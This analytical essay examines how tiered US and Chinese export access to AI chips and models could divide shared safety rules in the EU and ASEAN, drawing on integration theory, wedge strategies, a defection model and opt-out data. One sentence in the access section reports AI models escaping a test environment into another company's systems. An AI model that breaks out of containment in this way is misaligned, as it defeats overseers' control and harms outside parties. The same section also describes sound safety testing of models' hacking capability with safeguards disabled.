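# Tiered access to advanced AI and its effect on shared regional safety rules

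## What tiered access is and what common AI safety rules it could divide

Under tiered access, a state that supplies advanced artificial intelligence (AI) gives groups of countries different rights to buy AI chips or use AI models. Close allies might be allowed to buy freely and rivals to buy nothing, while most other countries might need permission or face a limit on how much they can buy. The United States set out a three-tier system in a January 2025 chip rule, which it withdrew four months later.

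A supplier that sorts countries one by one can put states that otherwise act together in different tiers. Blocs are regional groups of states that make common rules or guidelines, such as the European Union (EU), which has 27 members, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven since Timor-Leste joined in October 2025. Both have adopted common texts on the risks of AI. If some members can get the chips and models they want and others cannot, they may stop agreeing on how strict those texts should be, or stop applying them in the same way. Unequal access may also change nothing, since a government's chip supply may have little to do with its opinion of safety testing.

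### Who can ration advanced AI, and by what means

Rationing works because production is concentrated. Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips behind the leading models, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the compute used for frontier models, the most capable at a given time. A few firms in these two countries build those models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States and Moonshot and Alibaba in China. Latecomers also face rising costs. By the paper's figures, keeping up with the best developers costs at least twice as much each year as the year before, and perhaps three and a half times as much.

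The legal tool for tiered access is the export licence, a government permission that a seller needs before a controlled item goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department lists the controlled items, and for chips the main criterion is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Sales of a listed chip to some countries need no licence. For other countries, the company has to apply, naming the buyer and the intended use, and the department approves, approves with conditions, or refuses. After delivery, sending the chip on to a third country or handing it to another buyer in the same country can require a fresh licence. This requirement is meant to stop diversion, the passing on of a controlled item to someone who isn't allowed to have it. Tiers arise because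 the same chip is treated differently depending on the destination country.

Tiers can also arise without a published list. The department can send a single company what trade lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on named products. It did this in June 2026 for two of Anthropic's models, and according to Woodward and Rogoyski it published no criteria for the decision. Countries then fall into groups according to who receives a licence or an exemption, and everyone else has to guess the reasons.

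China also has export controls, but many of its best models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough compute can run the model without the developer's help. Beijing cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied, but it could block the release of the next one. A country that turns to Chinese models in case Washington restricts access would therefore depend on Beijing's decisions for new models, and it would still need chips to run them.

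### Chips, paid use and access for testing

"Access to AI" can mean at least three things, and they matter to a regulator for different reasons.

A country's supply of chips determines what it can build and run domestically. A national safety institute with its own compute can run an open-weight model and check the developer's safety results, while an institute without it must rent capacity abroad or trust those results. Chip supply also affects what a government wants from a safety rule, though the direction is hard to predict. A country with many data centres has an industry that will object to compliance costs, while a country with few chips has less industry to burden but may be more anxious about losing it.

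Most firms and ministries have no access to a frontier model's parameters. They pay to use the model over the internet while it runs on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. A regulator with this kind of access sees what any customer sees, a finished product with its safeguards on. The United States had not generally treated such remote use as an export until the June 2026 letter, which is one reason so few customers had planned for losing it. Withdrawing access also weakens regulators, because a safety law usually applies to a foreign developer only while the developer sells into the market. Once sales stop, the regulator loses much of its power over the company.

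Early access for safety testing reaches the fewest people and bears most directly on safety rules. In July 2026, the British and American government testing bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 with the leading closed American models on hacking tasks. They published their assessment four days before the date by which Moonshot had promised to release the full parameters. The testers disabled the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capability. In a simulated attack on a company network, where full control took 32 steps, the American models reached step 28.5 on average and Kimi K3 reached step 17. Ordinary customers could not have made this measurement because their versions of the closed models refuse many such requests.

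Governments outside this circle may learn of a danger late. In the same month, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU heard about it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese financial outlet Yicai.

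A country can rank high on one kind of access and low on another. A state that can buy as many chips as it wants may still have no access to a model before release, so a statement about a country's "tier" means little unless it specifies the kind of access.

### The common rules: a law in Europe, a guide in Southeast Asia

The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state. It rests on the treaty article for the single market, and the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) notes that it can only be amended at EU level. A member state therefore cannot repeal a provision on its own.

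The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices outright, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, and requires labels on AI-generated content. A separate part covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules in this part apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train the model (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). The developer must then evaluate and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents along with the steps taken to correct them. A voluntary code of practice sets out concrete steps for meeting these duties, which apply whether or not a developer signs it.

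Enforcement is split between the European Commission and national governments. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order corrections, and take a model off the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The evaluation unit had only 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

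National authorities do most of the oversight of high-risk systems, and members have moved at very different speeds. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had notified the Commission of the single contact point that the Act requires, as 高 reported from a European Parliament briefing. Amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties and gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Members have little room to differ in how they treat a frontier model, because a single office in Brussels applies that part of the law, but they have a good deal of room with a high-risk system such as a hiring tool.

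ASEAN has nothing comparable. Its voluntary *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) is for organisations that design or use "traditional" AI, roughly the kind that classifies data or makes recommendations. The guide sets out seven principles, including transparency and robustness, and advises organisations to assess a system's risk, then decide how closely a human should supervise it. It "does not replace or supersede any existing or upcoming laws". A supplement on generative AI (ASEAN, 2025) recommends that governments consider measures such as incident reporting and testing, and describes frontier risks as not yet widespread in the region. No ASEAN body can inspect a model or fine a developer under either text. Speaking as ASEAN's Secretary-General, Kao (2026) called the guide a "baseline standard" in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, but members face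 no consequences for falling below it.

ASEAN leaders agreed in October 2025 to create a voluntary, non-binding AI Safety Network, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. In November 2026 the members signed a legally binding digital economy agreement that covers cooperation on AI, though chiefly as a matter of trade. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reported that they will carry it out at different speeds.

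AI rules already vary across ASEAN. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, while the frameworks in Brunei, Malaysia and Singapore are voluntary, according to Fulcrum's *What is shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) governance policies in Southeast Asia*. The members were never under one rule, so any study of the effects of chip tiers there has to take these existing differences as its baseline.

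### Choosing to stand aside and being sorted by a supplier

Political scientists use the term differentiated integration when a common rule binds some members of a bloc but not others. Sometimes this happens because a member wanted it. In the EU, a member may negotiate an opt-out, which is a right not to take part in a common policy. Denmark has one for the euro. At least nine members may also adopt a measure without the rest, under a procedure called enhanced cooperation.

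The US or Chinese government decides from outside the bloc which tier of access each member gets, based on its own judgement of alliances and diversion risk. This changes what members can buy but not their legal duties to one another. Any effect on the safety rules depends on what governments then decide to do.

Research on differences within blocs mostly studies opt-outs, and its findings may not apply to tiered access because countries with opt-outs selected themselves. A government that negotiates its way out of a policy was usually lukewarm about it, and often about the bloc. If it later drifts further from its partners, the opt-out may have caused the drift, or the earlier reluctance may have caused both. A supplier of advanced AI selects countries on other grounds, and may well put the strongest supporter of common safety rules in the lower tier. For such a country, the opt-out record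 could exaggerate the danger. It could also understate it. If countries with opt-outs keep cooperating loyally in other fields, they do so after getting what they asked for. A country that a foreign government has ranked below its neighbour did not ask for that, and may be less willing to cooperate.

Tiered access also differs from an opt-out in how it is negotiated. The other members negotiate an opt-out with the member concerned, and they can attach conditions or let it opt back in later. They have no say in a supplier's list, which the supplier can change at any time, so members in the upper group cannot be sure of staying there. A supplier can also privately offer one member better access in return for a favour, conceivably a softer line on regulation. EU opt-outs involve no permanent outside party comparable to the supplier.

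Some lessons should still apply to tiered AI access. If officials who miss joint work on a policy lose contacts and expertise, then regulators who cannot join the testing of a new model probably lose them too, and it hardly matters whether their own government or someone else kept them out. Evidence about how exclusion affects officials' work applies better to AI than evidence about political loyalty.

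### What a division would look like

In a hypothetical bloc of ten states, one shared safety rule requires developers to report any serious incident within fifteen days. A supplier lets four of the states buy chips without limit and caps purchases by the other six.

In a formal split, different safety rules legally bind different members. For example, two of the capped states could negotiate a protocol that exempts them from the reporting rule, hoping to attract developers despite the cap. Companies there would not have to report, while those in the other eight states would still have to do so within fifteen days.

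Dilution means weakening or delaying a common rule for every member at once. For example, the capped states argue that their firms cannot manage both scarce compute and a short paperwork deadline, and all ten members agree to extend the deadline to ninety days.

Under uneven enforcement, member states share the same rules but apply them at different speeds or with different strictness. For example, a regulator in a state with unrestricted access might open a case the week after a company misses a deadline. A regulator in a state with capped access might send a reminder and close the file because the company at fault owns the country's only large data centre.

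A formal split is the easiest of these to see because it is written into law, but in the EU it is also the hardest to bring about because it would take a change at EU level. Detecting uneven enforcement requires counting cases, staff and delays, and the eight contact points show that plenty of it exists for reasons unrelated to chips. In both cases, a difference between members would point to tiered access if it followed the line the supplier drew between them and appeared after the supplier drew it. Dilution affects every member alike, so the evidence has to come from which governments asked for the weaker rule in negotiations and what reasons they gave.

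Unequal treatment might instead bring the members closer together. The ten states could buy chips jointly, open a shared testing laboratory and cut the reporting deadline to ten days. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a partial precedent in satellite navigation, where Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, because Washington might switch off GPS. But that threat affected all Europeans equally, whereas tiered access gives the favoured members a reason to leave things as they are, which makes a joint response harder to organise. A bloc that does pool its chips might also loosen its safety rules in the same package to help the new industry, so a joint purchase does not by itself show that common rules are stronger.

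## What theory predicts when members of a bloc get unequal access

For about thirty years, political scientists who study the EU have asked why some members stay outside a common policy and whether they later join. Security scholars ask how a powerful state can break up other countries' partnerships. Both groups wrote mostly about currencies, borders, trade and military alliances, so their arguments need some adapting to apply to chips and AI safety rules.

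### Why members stay outside a common rule, and what brings them in

By the mid-1990s there were about thirty models of a less uniform Europe. Stubb (1996), in *A Categorization of Differentiated Integration*, sorted them by time, space and matter. Under multi-speed integration (time), all members have the same goal but some reach it later. Under variable geometry (space), some members go further and the others may never follow. Under à la carte integration (matter), each member picks the policies it wants.

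The hypothetical bloc of ten states, with its fifteen-day deadline for reporting AI incidents, could divide in any of these ways. The six states whose chip purchases the supplier has capped might get two more years to comply (multi-speed). The four uncapped states might form a permanent inner group with stricter testing (variable geometry). Or one state might accept incident reporting but refuse outside evaluation of models (à la carte). A multi-speed delay does the least damage because it has an end date, but tiered access could remove that date. If the capped states get extra time until they can buy enough chips, a foreign government decides when the delay ends.

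Stubb's categories describe splits without explaining them. Kölliker (2001), in *Bringing Together Or Driving Apart the Union?*, tried to explain what happens after some members go ahead with closer cooperation and others refuse. In his theory, the outcome depends on whether the group can keep outsiders from enjoying the benefits of cooperation, and whether each additional user shrinks those benefits, leaves them unchanged or increases them. These two properties give six types of good. Reluctant members are most likely to join when the group can shut them out and the benefit grows with every participant, which economists call an excludable network effect. They are least likely to join when nobody can be shut out and each user leaves less for the rest, as in an open fishery.

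Kölliker compared this prediction with four policies. Monetary union, the passport-free Schengen area and the Dublin Convention on asylum claims drew in members that had hesitated, but tax harmonisation did not. A government can gain by staying out of a tax agreement, because keeping its taxes low while its neighbours agree on a higher rate can attract companies from them. Four policies are a small test, and the article was published before euro banknotes entered circulation. Denmark still uses its opt-out from the euro, so even the most favourable type of good doesn't bring every member in.

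An AI safety rule produces several benefits of different types, and Kölliker's test has to take them one at a time.

Market access is a good incentive for states to take part in shared rules. If approval in one member state lets a developer sell a hiring tool in all of them, that approval becomes more valuable with each state that takes part. Participating states can also deny this access to tools from countries outside the arrangement. A government that opts out therefore hurts its own exporters and has a reason to rejoin.

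Although the market draws a reluctant member toward adopting the rule, lower accident risk gives it a reason to stay out. Suppose the rule makes a developer repair a model that could help attackers break into hospital networks. Hospitals in a country that never adopted the rule also become safer, because attackers lose the tool everywhere. That country gets most of the protection while its companies avoid the paperwork.

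Some safety benefits are easier to withhold from non-members. Regulators in a bloc can share incident reports and test results only with each other, and each new participant brings more incidents to learn from. A bloc that fears losing members could devote more of its safety work to this kind of sharing, although withholding a warning from a neighbour would be hard to defend if the danger could spread back across the border.

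Competition for data centres looks most like taxation, Kölliker's failed case. When a supplier caps the number of chips that reach a region, a data centre built in one member state may mean one fewer for its neighbour. A government might loosen its safety rules to attract the investment, and the stricter its neighbours' rules are, the more it stands to gain.

The EU AI Act governs access to a market of 27 countries, whereas the ASEAN guide doesn't open any market, so ASEAN lacks the strongest incentive for members to stay together. But Anghel and Jones (2025) argue in *From Club to Commons* that the EU began as a club with benefits only for its members and became a system of shared resources that it cannot easily deny to anyone. If so, the threat of losing the market works better on a country outside the EU than on a member that applies the rules loosely and keeps selling everywhere.

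*Ever looser union* (Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and Rittberger, 2011) points out that Kölliker's theory concerns the effects of a split more than its causes. The paper explains splits through interdependence, meaning how far one country's actions affect another, and politicisation, meaning how far an issue becomes a public dispute at home. Interdependence gives governments a reason to make common rules, while politicisation makes it harder for them to hand over control. If a policy matters to every member but arouses strong opposition in only a few, it tends to go ahead without those few. For example, Danish voters rejected the euro in a referendum in 2000, when most of the EU had already adopted it.

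Chip tiers could alter both conditions. A capped country depends more on the supplier, and perhaps also on neighbours with computing power to rent out. Its public may resent being in the lower group, but the theory doesn't predict whom voters will blame. If they blame the supplier, a common European rule may become more popular, but if they think Brussels provoked the supplier by regulating its companies, the rule becomes a liability.

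Theory is more useful for predicting the legal form of a split. Winzen and Schimmelfennig find that members obtain opt-outs from treaty changes only in the core powers of the state, a category that usually includes money, policing and defence but not market law such as the AI Act. Schimmelfennig and Tekin (2023) argue in *Die differenzierte Integration und die Zukunft der Europäischen Union* that the EU's recent crises were poorly suited to separate arrangements for some members, partly because they affected policies that were already highly integrated. A dispute over an existing single-market regulation would probably present the same difficulty.

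Members also consider how opting out would affect their bargaining power. *The Politics of Multispeed Integration in the European Union* (Slapin and Jensen, 2015) examines when ambitious members propose going ahead alone, when reluctant members propose it, and when either camp resists. The answer depends largely on voting rules. In the ten-state bloc, suppose that a new rule needs seven votes, four states want a strict rule and six want a loose one. The strict group has to win over three of the others and will make concessions to get them. If three of the loose states opt out, seven states remain, a similar majority takes five votes, and the strict group has to win over only one more state.

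The three states that left have no vote on the strict rule, but their companies must still meet it when they sell to the other seven. The three states that stayed but prefer a loose rule have lost their allies. A reluctant government may therefore do better by staying in and weakening the rule for everyone, especially if its companies export a lot. Unequal access to chips might give the six states that prefer a loose rule a common complaint and so help them keep voting together.

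### How a supplier can use unequal access

A supplier's strength depends partly on its place in the trade network. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, observe that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs because each new user has reason to join the one others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut other countries off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can collect information from what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

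To have these powers, a state needs laws and agencies that can direct the companies at the hub, as well as the right location. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging system through which about 11,000 financial institutions in more than 200 countries exchanged payment instructions in 2016. The United States and its allies could watch and block SWIFT traffic if they agreed with one another. On the internet, the United States could collect information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other countries off.

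Export licensing lets Washington stop a chip sale, and Washington learns from the applications who is building what. But the supply chain also runs through other countries. TSMC's factories in Taiwan depend on ASML, a Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Because the Netherlands has something Washington needs, it may get better treatment than other EU members.

Refusing a licence blocks new chips but doesn't affect those already delivered. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer at once.

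Farrell and Newman explain how a supplier gets leverage. Research on wedge strategies, which are attempts to prevent or break up an opposing coalition, examines how a state might use that leverage to divide others. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argues that the wedges with large effects rely on selective accommodation, or concessions that detach some potential opponents and leave the rest isolated. Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939 is one of the two main examples. Threats are riskier because they can give the targets a reason to unite. Izumikawa replies that coercion has succeeded often enough to make Crawford's rule too simple, and that states turn to coercion when they perceive a grave threat.

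According to Lee (2022), in *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies*, a summary of a seminar at the research organisation CNA, Crawford advises a state trying to divide a bloc to ask whether it can offer more than its rival of what the target wants most, and whether it can deliver alone and within a reasonable time. Chip export licences do well on this test because one government department can grant them and a country short of compute may want little else as much. China's open-weight models do not remove the need for compute.

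The CNA analysts at the seminar had studied six Chinese and Russian attempts to loosen American alliances between 2013 and 2021. They found one clear success, Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from its NATO allies. Chinese pressure on Australia drove it closer to the United States. Of the six cases, Turkey's most resembles a chip deal because an outside supplier offered advanced equipment to a single member. But one success in six is a poor record for a deliberate strategy, and American chip controls aim mainly at China. If tiers divide a bloc, the division may be a by-product, and it would then depend on where the supplier fears chips will be diverted. A government trying to divide the EU would instead grant licences to the members with decisive votes.

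Crawford also warned that unanimity rules are a weak point, because an outsider can paralyse an alliance by winning over one member, even a very weak one. But trade negotiations show that a veto can also protect a bloc. In *What Single Voice?* (2000), a study of talks between the EU and the United States, Meunier argued that the effect depends on which side wants to change existing policy. If the United States wants the EU to change its policy, a veto for every member makes the EU a tough bargainer, because the United States can get no more than the most reluctant member will concede. If the EU wants American policy to change, the veto weakens it, because the United States needs only one member to block the demand. Majority voting makes the EU easier to move when the United States wants change, and harder to divide when the EU does.

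In two of Meunier's cases, the United States made separate deals with EU members, with different results. During a dispute over public contracts in 1993, American officials publicised a telecommunications deal with Germany, hoping to break European unity. EU law on public contracts needed only a qualified majority, so Germany could not stop the common effort, and in 1994 the United States accepted several of the original European demands. In aviation, members had not authorised the EU to negotiate for them, so the Netherlands could sign an "open skies" agreement in 1992, and other small members followed. By the time the EU obtained a limited mandate in 1996, the United States had improved its position.

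Chip access resembles aviation because governments can discuss data centres and supplies with Washington one by one, and a supplier can start with whichever is most willing. The AI Act resembles public contracts because amending it requires a qualified majority, currently at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A supplier therefore cannot get a safety duty removed by winning over one government, and one government cannot keep the duty if enough others want it removed. A smaller group can block a new, stricter law, but it needs at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. ASEAN decides by consensus, so a supplier that opposes a proposed regional rule may need to win over only one government to block it.

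Meunier's model takes each member's preferences as given, but unequal access might change them. A government that was happy with the AI Act in 2024 may feel differently once it believes the Act is reducing its supply of chips. Unity is also a limited remedy. Da Conceição-Heldt's *When speaking with a single voice isn't enough* draws attention to unequal bargaining power, and a united EU would still have to buy most of its chips from the same companies.

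### A worked model of one member's choice

Most of these considerations fit into one inequality. A member defects from the common safety rule if

p × a > m + s

Here *a* is the value of better access, *p* is the chance that defecting brings it, and *m* and *s* are the market and safety benefits that the member loses. The units are arbitrary, and the numbers below only illustrate the reasoning.

Suppose *a* is 10, *m* is 4 and *s* is 1, so that a member loses 5 by defecting. Its expected gain is 3 if *p* is 0.3, so it stays, and 7 if *p* is 0.7, so it leaves. The member leaves once *p* exceeds 0.5.

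The value of *s* is low because members can free-ride. If the rule gives each member safety worth 6, a member that leaves alone keeps 5 of this because the others still make developers fix dangerous models. If the bloc could not exclude the defector from its market, *m* would be 0 and the member would leave even at *p* = 0.3, since 3 is more than 1. If the bloc instead raised *s* to 4 by reserving warnings and test results for participants, the member would stay even at *p* = 0.7, since 7 is less than 8.

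One departure can also lead to others. Suppose that each departure lowers *m* by 0.5 for the remaining members, because a common approval is worth less in a smaller market. At *p* = 0.4, no member wants to leave first, because 4 is less than 5. But if three members leave for some other reason, a remaining member gives up only 3.5 by leaving, so all those with the same odds will leave too.

The hardest number to justify is *p*, which should measure how much defecting improves a country's chance of better access, since some countries would get it anyway. For a member with a 0.3 chance if it stays and a 0.7 chance if it leaves, *p* is 0.4. If better access is worth 10, the expected gain is 4, which does not make up for a loss of 5. A member already in the top tier has nothing to gain by leaving.

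It is also unclear why abandoning a safety rule would improve access. Looser incident reporting does not keep chips away from a forbidden buyer, so a supplier that cares only about diversion has no reason to reward it. For *p* to be large, the supplier must want weaker rules, perhaps because its own companies complain about the existing ones, and must be willing to grant licences in return.

Now suppose the supplier grants access only to the bloc as a whole. A member that defects alone gains no access, so *p* is 0 and it stays. The members might still weaken the rule together. Because they would still share a common rule, none would lose its market benefit, but each would lose more safety than a lone defector would. Weakening the rule by a third would take away 2 of each member's 6 units of safety. If this gave the bloc a 0.3 chance of access worth 10 to each member, the expected gain of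 3 would exceed the loss. Scrapping the rule would take away all 6 units, which is worthwhile for a 0.7 chance of access but not for a 0.3 chance. Bloc-wide access therefore protects unity more reliably than safety. A supplier could get a modest weakening of the rule by offering a chance of access too low to tempt any single member to leave.

An EU member cannot legally leave the AI Act without leaving the Union. A government that wants to defect can seek an amendment, which would dilute the Act if enough other members supported it, or it can keep the law and enforce it weakly. A country that enforces weakly loses little, because it stays in the market and gives up only part of the safety benefit, say 0.5. The European Commission can take a negligent member to court, and that risk might add another 1 to the loss. The total loss is then 1.5, so a 0.2 improvement in the odds, which brings an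 expected gain of 2, is enough to make weak enforcement worthwhile. Even a government that would never have left if the law allowed it might enforce the Act weakly.

A member state can offer the supplier only limited leniency, because the AI Office in Brussels, not the national authorities, supervises the developers of frontier models. An American government seeking relief for those developers would gain little from a lenient regulator in one capital and would do better to press for an amendment to the shared rules. A national regulator could still be lenient without any offer from the supplier, for example by sparing the owner of its country's only large data centre.

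Dilution and uneven enforcement have been studied less than formal splits. Both create flexibility without legal differences between members, and Schimmelfennig, Leuffen and de Vries note in *Differentiated integration in the European Union* that scholars still rarely take account of such methods.

### When conditional access spreads a common standard

Unequal access could also make rules more alike if a supplier sold freely to countries that met a published standard and restricted sales to the others. A member that fell below that standard would lose access, which would reverse the incentive in the model. The January 2025 American chip rule is a partial precedent because it attached security conditions to some sales.

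Suppose access is worth 10 to a country, and complying with safety rules means giving up 4 but raises its chance of access from 0.2 to 0.8. Compliance then brings an expected gain of 6, which exceeds the 4 given up, so even a government with no interest in safety will comply. The countries with the lowest standards have the most to change, so differences within the bloc should narrow. This would matter most in ASEAN, whose common guide is voluntary, because a supplier can enforce the rules by stopping the next shipment, without a regional court or inspectorate.

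Kölliker's theory supports the argument, because a supplier can withhold chips from countries that do not comply. If complying countries can also rent computing power to one another, access becomes more valuable as more of them qualify, and this network effect draws in reluctant states. Crawford's preference for rewards over threats also supports the argument. Companies may spread the standard further than governments do, since an operator with approved procedures in one country will probably use them in its other data centres. A government that has trained inspectors to satisfy the supplier can also employ them under its own safety law. The EU similarly uses access to its market to influence labour standards and human rights among its trading partners.

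The effect on AI safety depends largely on what the supplier's conditions require. Guards, background checks and chip tracking protect a data centre from theft and diversion, but the operator may still run an untested model. A supplier could therefore spread strong security standards throughout a region without making the region's safety rules any more uniform.

The incentive also disappears if a country cannot change its tier. Where the supplier ranks countries by alliance, a government that spends 4 on compliance still has only a 0.2 chance of access. Distrust of the offer can also remove the incentive. If a government sees an even chance that the supplier will withdraw the scheme before the investment pays off, the expected gain falls from 6 to 3 and compliance is no longer worthwhile. A rival supplier with no conditions would have the same effect by lowering the value of access through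 the scheme.

Conditional access can also create a new division within a bloc. If the supplier exempts its closest allies from the conditions, only the capped members have to raise their standards, and they may end up with stricter rules than the favoured members. The supplier's standard may also differ from the bloc's. For example, if companies had to report incidents to an American agency as a condition of access, practice would become uniform across Southeast Asia, but ASEAN's own institutions would have less to do.

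### Predictions that later evidence could contradict

- **Legal form:** No EU member will obtain an exemption from the AI Act because of its chip or model access. A single such exemption would contradict this.
- **Dilution:** If unequal access weakens common rules, lower-tier governments will ask for delays or exemptions more often than upper-tier governments, and the gap will open after the supplier announces the tiers. The prediction fails if upper-tier governments lead the requests or if the gap is older than the tiers.
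- **Enforcement:** Differences that follow the tiers will appear in the work of national authorities, for example in staffing, cases opened and penalties. If lower-tier authorities are no slower or more lenient than the others once their earlier records are taken into account, the prediction is wrong.
- **The supplier's demands:** Members will loosen safety rules in exchange for access only where the supplier has shown that it wants looser rules. A government that loosened its rules to win favour with a supplier concerned solely with diversion would be a counterexample.
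- **Bloc-wide offers:** When a supplier offers the same access to all members and refuses separate terms, members will stop offering it individual concessions on safety. Continued individual concessions would count against this.
- **Conditional access:** Countries that can reach a better tier by meeting a safety condition will adopt that condition faster than comparable countries whose tier is fixed. Equal rates of adoption would contradict the claim that conditional access spreads standards.

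## Statistical studies and surveys of opt-outs in the European Union

Political scientists at ETH Zurich and the University of Konstanz have recorded cases since the 1950s in which a rule in an EU treaty or law applied in some member states but not in others. They call each case a differentiation. The EUDIFF1 dataset covers the treaties, and EUDIFF2 covers legislation, mainly regulations and directives adopted under the treaties. The counts show how often member states have split over other common rules, in which policies and for how long, which gives a rough idea of how likely a formal split over the AI Act is.

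### What counts as a differentiation

In the treaty data, a differentiation begins when a treaty rule has no legal force in a member state and ends when the rule starts to apply there. Winzen and Schimmelfennig, in *Vertragsentwicklung und Differenzierung in der europäischen Integration*, count exemptions from several articles as one differentiation if they concern the same member and policy and start in the same year. Otherwise, staying out of Schengen could count as up to 175 differentiations, and a restriction on the movement of workers as only one. Denmark's opt-out from the euro is one differentiation. A country that also stayed out of a later euro treaty, such as the 2012 treaty on the euro area's rescue fund, has another.

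How common opt-outs appear depends heavily on the unit counted. About 43% of treaty articles did not apply in every member state in 2013, compared with 1 or 2% before the late 1980s. But Schimmelfennig and Tekin, who count differentiations instead of articles, found only 61 in force in early 2023, the lowest number since the eastern enlargement of 2004. The figure for articles is high partly because a few large policies, such as Schengen, take up many articles.

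In *Opting out from European Union legislation*, Duttle, Holzinger and colleagues (2017) looked for provisions that exempt at least one member state from a rule that otherwise applies to all. They separated exemptions in force from clauses that allow a member state to claim one, usually by notifying the Commission. They weighted all exemptions equally, whether they concerned monetary union or the paperwork for transporting waste.

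Neither dataset covers dilution or uneven enforcement. The EU's postponement of many of the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026 would not add to the count because it applied to all 27 members. A member's failure to set up its contact point would not add to it either, because the researchers leave out differences in compliance. If unequal access to chips led governments to weaken or neglect the Act, EUDIFF2 would still record the law as uniform.

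### How many there were and how long they lasted

InDivEU, an EU-funded research project, extended the data on differentiations to 2020 and found that two thirds had expired, according to *Charting the many paths to integration with the EU*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The remaining third concerned major policies such as the euro.

How long a differentiation lasts depends heavily on its origin. Schimmelfennig and Tekin found that almost 90% of the treaty differentiations that began with a country's accession had ended by early 2023, while more than 40% of the differentiations that came from deeper integration in core state powers, such as money and border control, were still in force. Britain's departure in 2020 also lowered the total, since Britain held a seventh of all active differentiations.

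Exemptions from legislation are more common than the treaty numbers suggest, but they are narrow. Between 1958 and 2012 the EU adopted 4,456 laws that fit Duttle and colleagues' criteria, and 752 of them (16.9%) exempted at least one member. Of the 58,439 articles in those laws, only 2,052 (3.5%) had an exemption. A member that obtained one was therefore usually exempt from a few articles and had to follow the rest of the law.

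New exemptions came in waves, mostly after enlargements. The largest wave followed German reunification in 1990, when EU law began to apply in the former East Germany. Germany received 98 temporary exemptions, and most ended after five years. Over the whole period, Britain and Denmark each obtained five or more new exemptions a year on average, while Belgium and the Netherlands obtained fewer than two.

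Later studies have not found that the EU is steadily fragmenting. The book *Ever Looser Union?* (2020) analyses newer versions of the data, which according to Winzen run to 2020 for treaties and 2018 for legislation. *Differentiated EU integration* (Schimmelfennig and Winzen, 2020) found that the number of differentiations had risen, but no faster than the EU's membership, range of policies and output of law. *A Quantitative Analysis of Legal Integration and Differentiation in the European Union* (Chiocchetti, 2023) revised both datasets and concluded that the EU resorts to differentiation reluctantly and without a consistent pattern.

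Many exemptions are introduced long after the law itself. In Duttle and colleagues' data, on average 38% of differentiations appeared at the outset, 66% within seven years and 75% within eleven. The AI Act is only two years old, so if no member obtains an exemption because of its chip supply by the end of 2026, that will be weak evidence that none ever will.

### How common they are in single-market rules

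Opt-outs from treaty changes are rare in the fields closest to AI safety. Winzen and Schimmelfennig examined the four treaty revisions from Maastricht to Lisbon and identified 1,893 occasions for a new opt-out, each a combination of one revision, one policy and one member. Members obtained 29 opt-outs, 25 of them in core state powers. The other four were Britain's temporary opt-out from social policy and three exceptions on capital movements. Members obtained none on the free movement of goods, the harmonisation of national laws or consumer protection. In the paper's statistical model, the chance of a new opt-out was 5.6% in core state powers and 0.3% elsewhere.

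These figures make the single market look more uniform than it is, because the treaties contain few detailed product rules that a member state could want an exemption from. Legislation is a better guide, and the shares below are calculated from Duttle and colleagues' counts for 1958 to 2012. Each observation is one law in one member state in one year, so a long exemption counts more than a short one.

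| Policy area | Observations | With an exemption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | 6,662 | 383 | 5.7% |
| Justice and interior | 32,457 | 940 | 2.9% |
| Agriculture | 233,301 | 5,634 | 2.4% |
| Market | 216,980 | 3,808 | 1.8% |
| Health and consumer protection | 48,489 | 602 | 1.2% |
| Environment and energy | 49,290 | 559 | 1.1% |
| Social policy | 22,288 | 212 | 1.0% |
| Transport | 91,595 | 845 | 0.9% |
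| Foreign policy | 11,540 | 4 | 0.03% |

Duttle and colleagues sorted harmonising laws by subject, and the AI Act would probably fall under the market or under health and consumer protection. In those areas, a member state was exempt from part of a law in only one or two of every hundred observations. Exemptions from regulatory laws have become somewhat more common since the 2000s.

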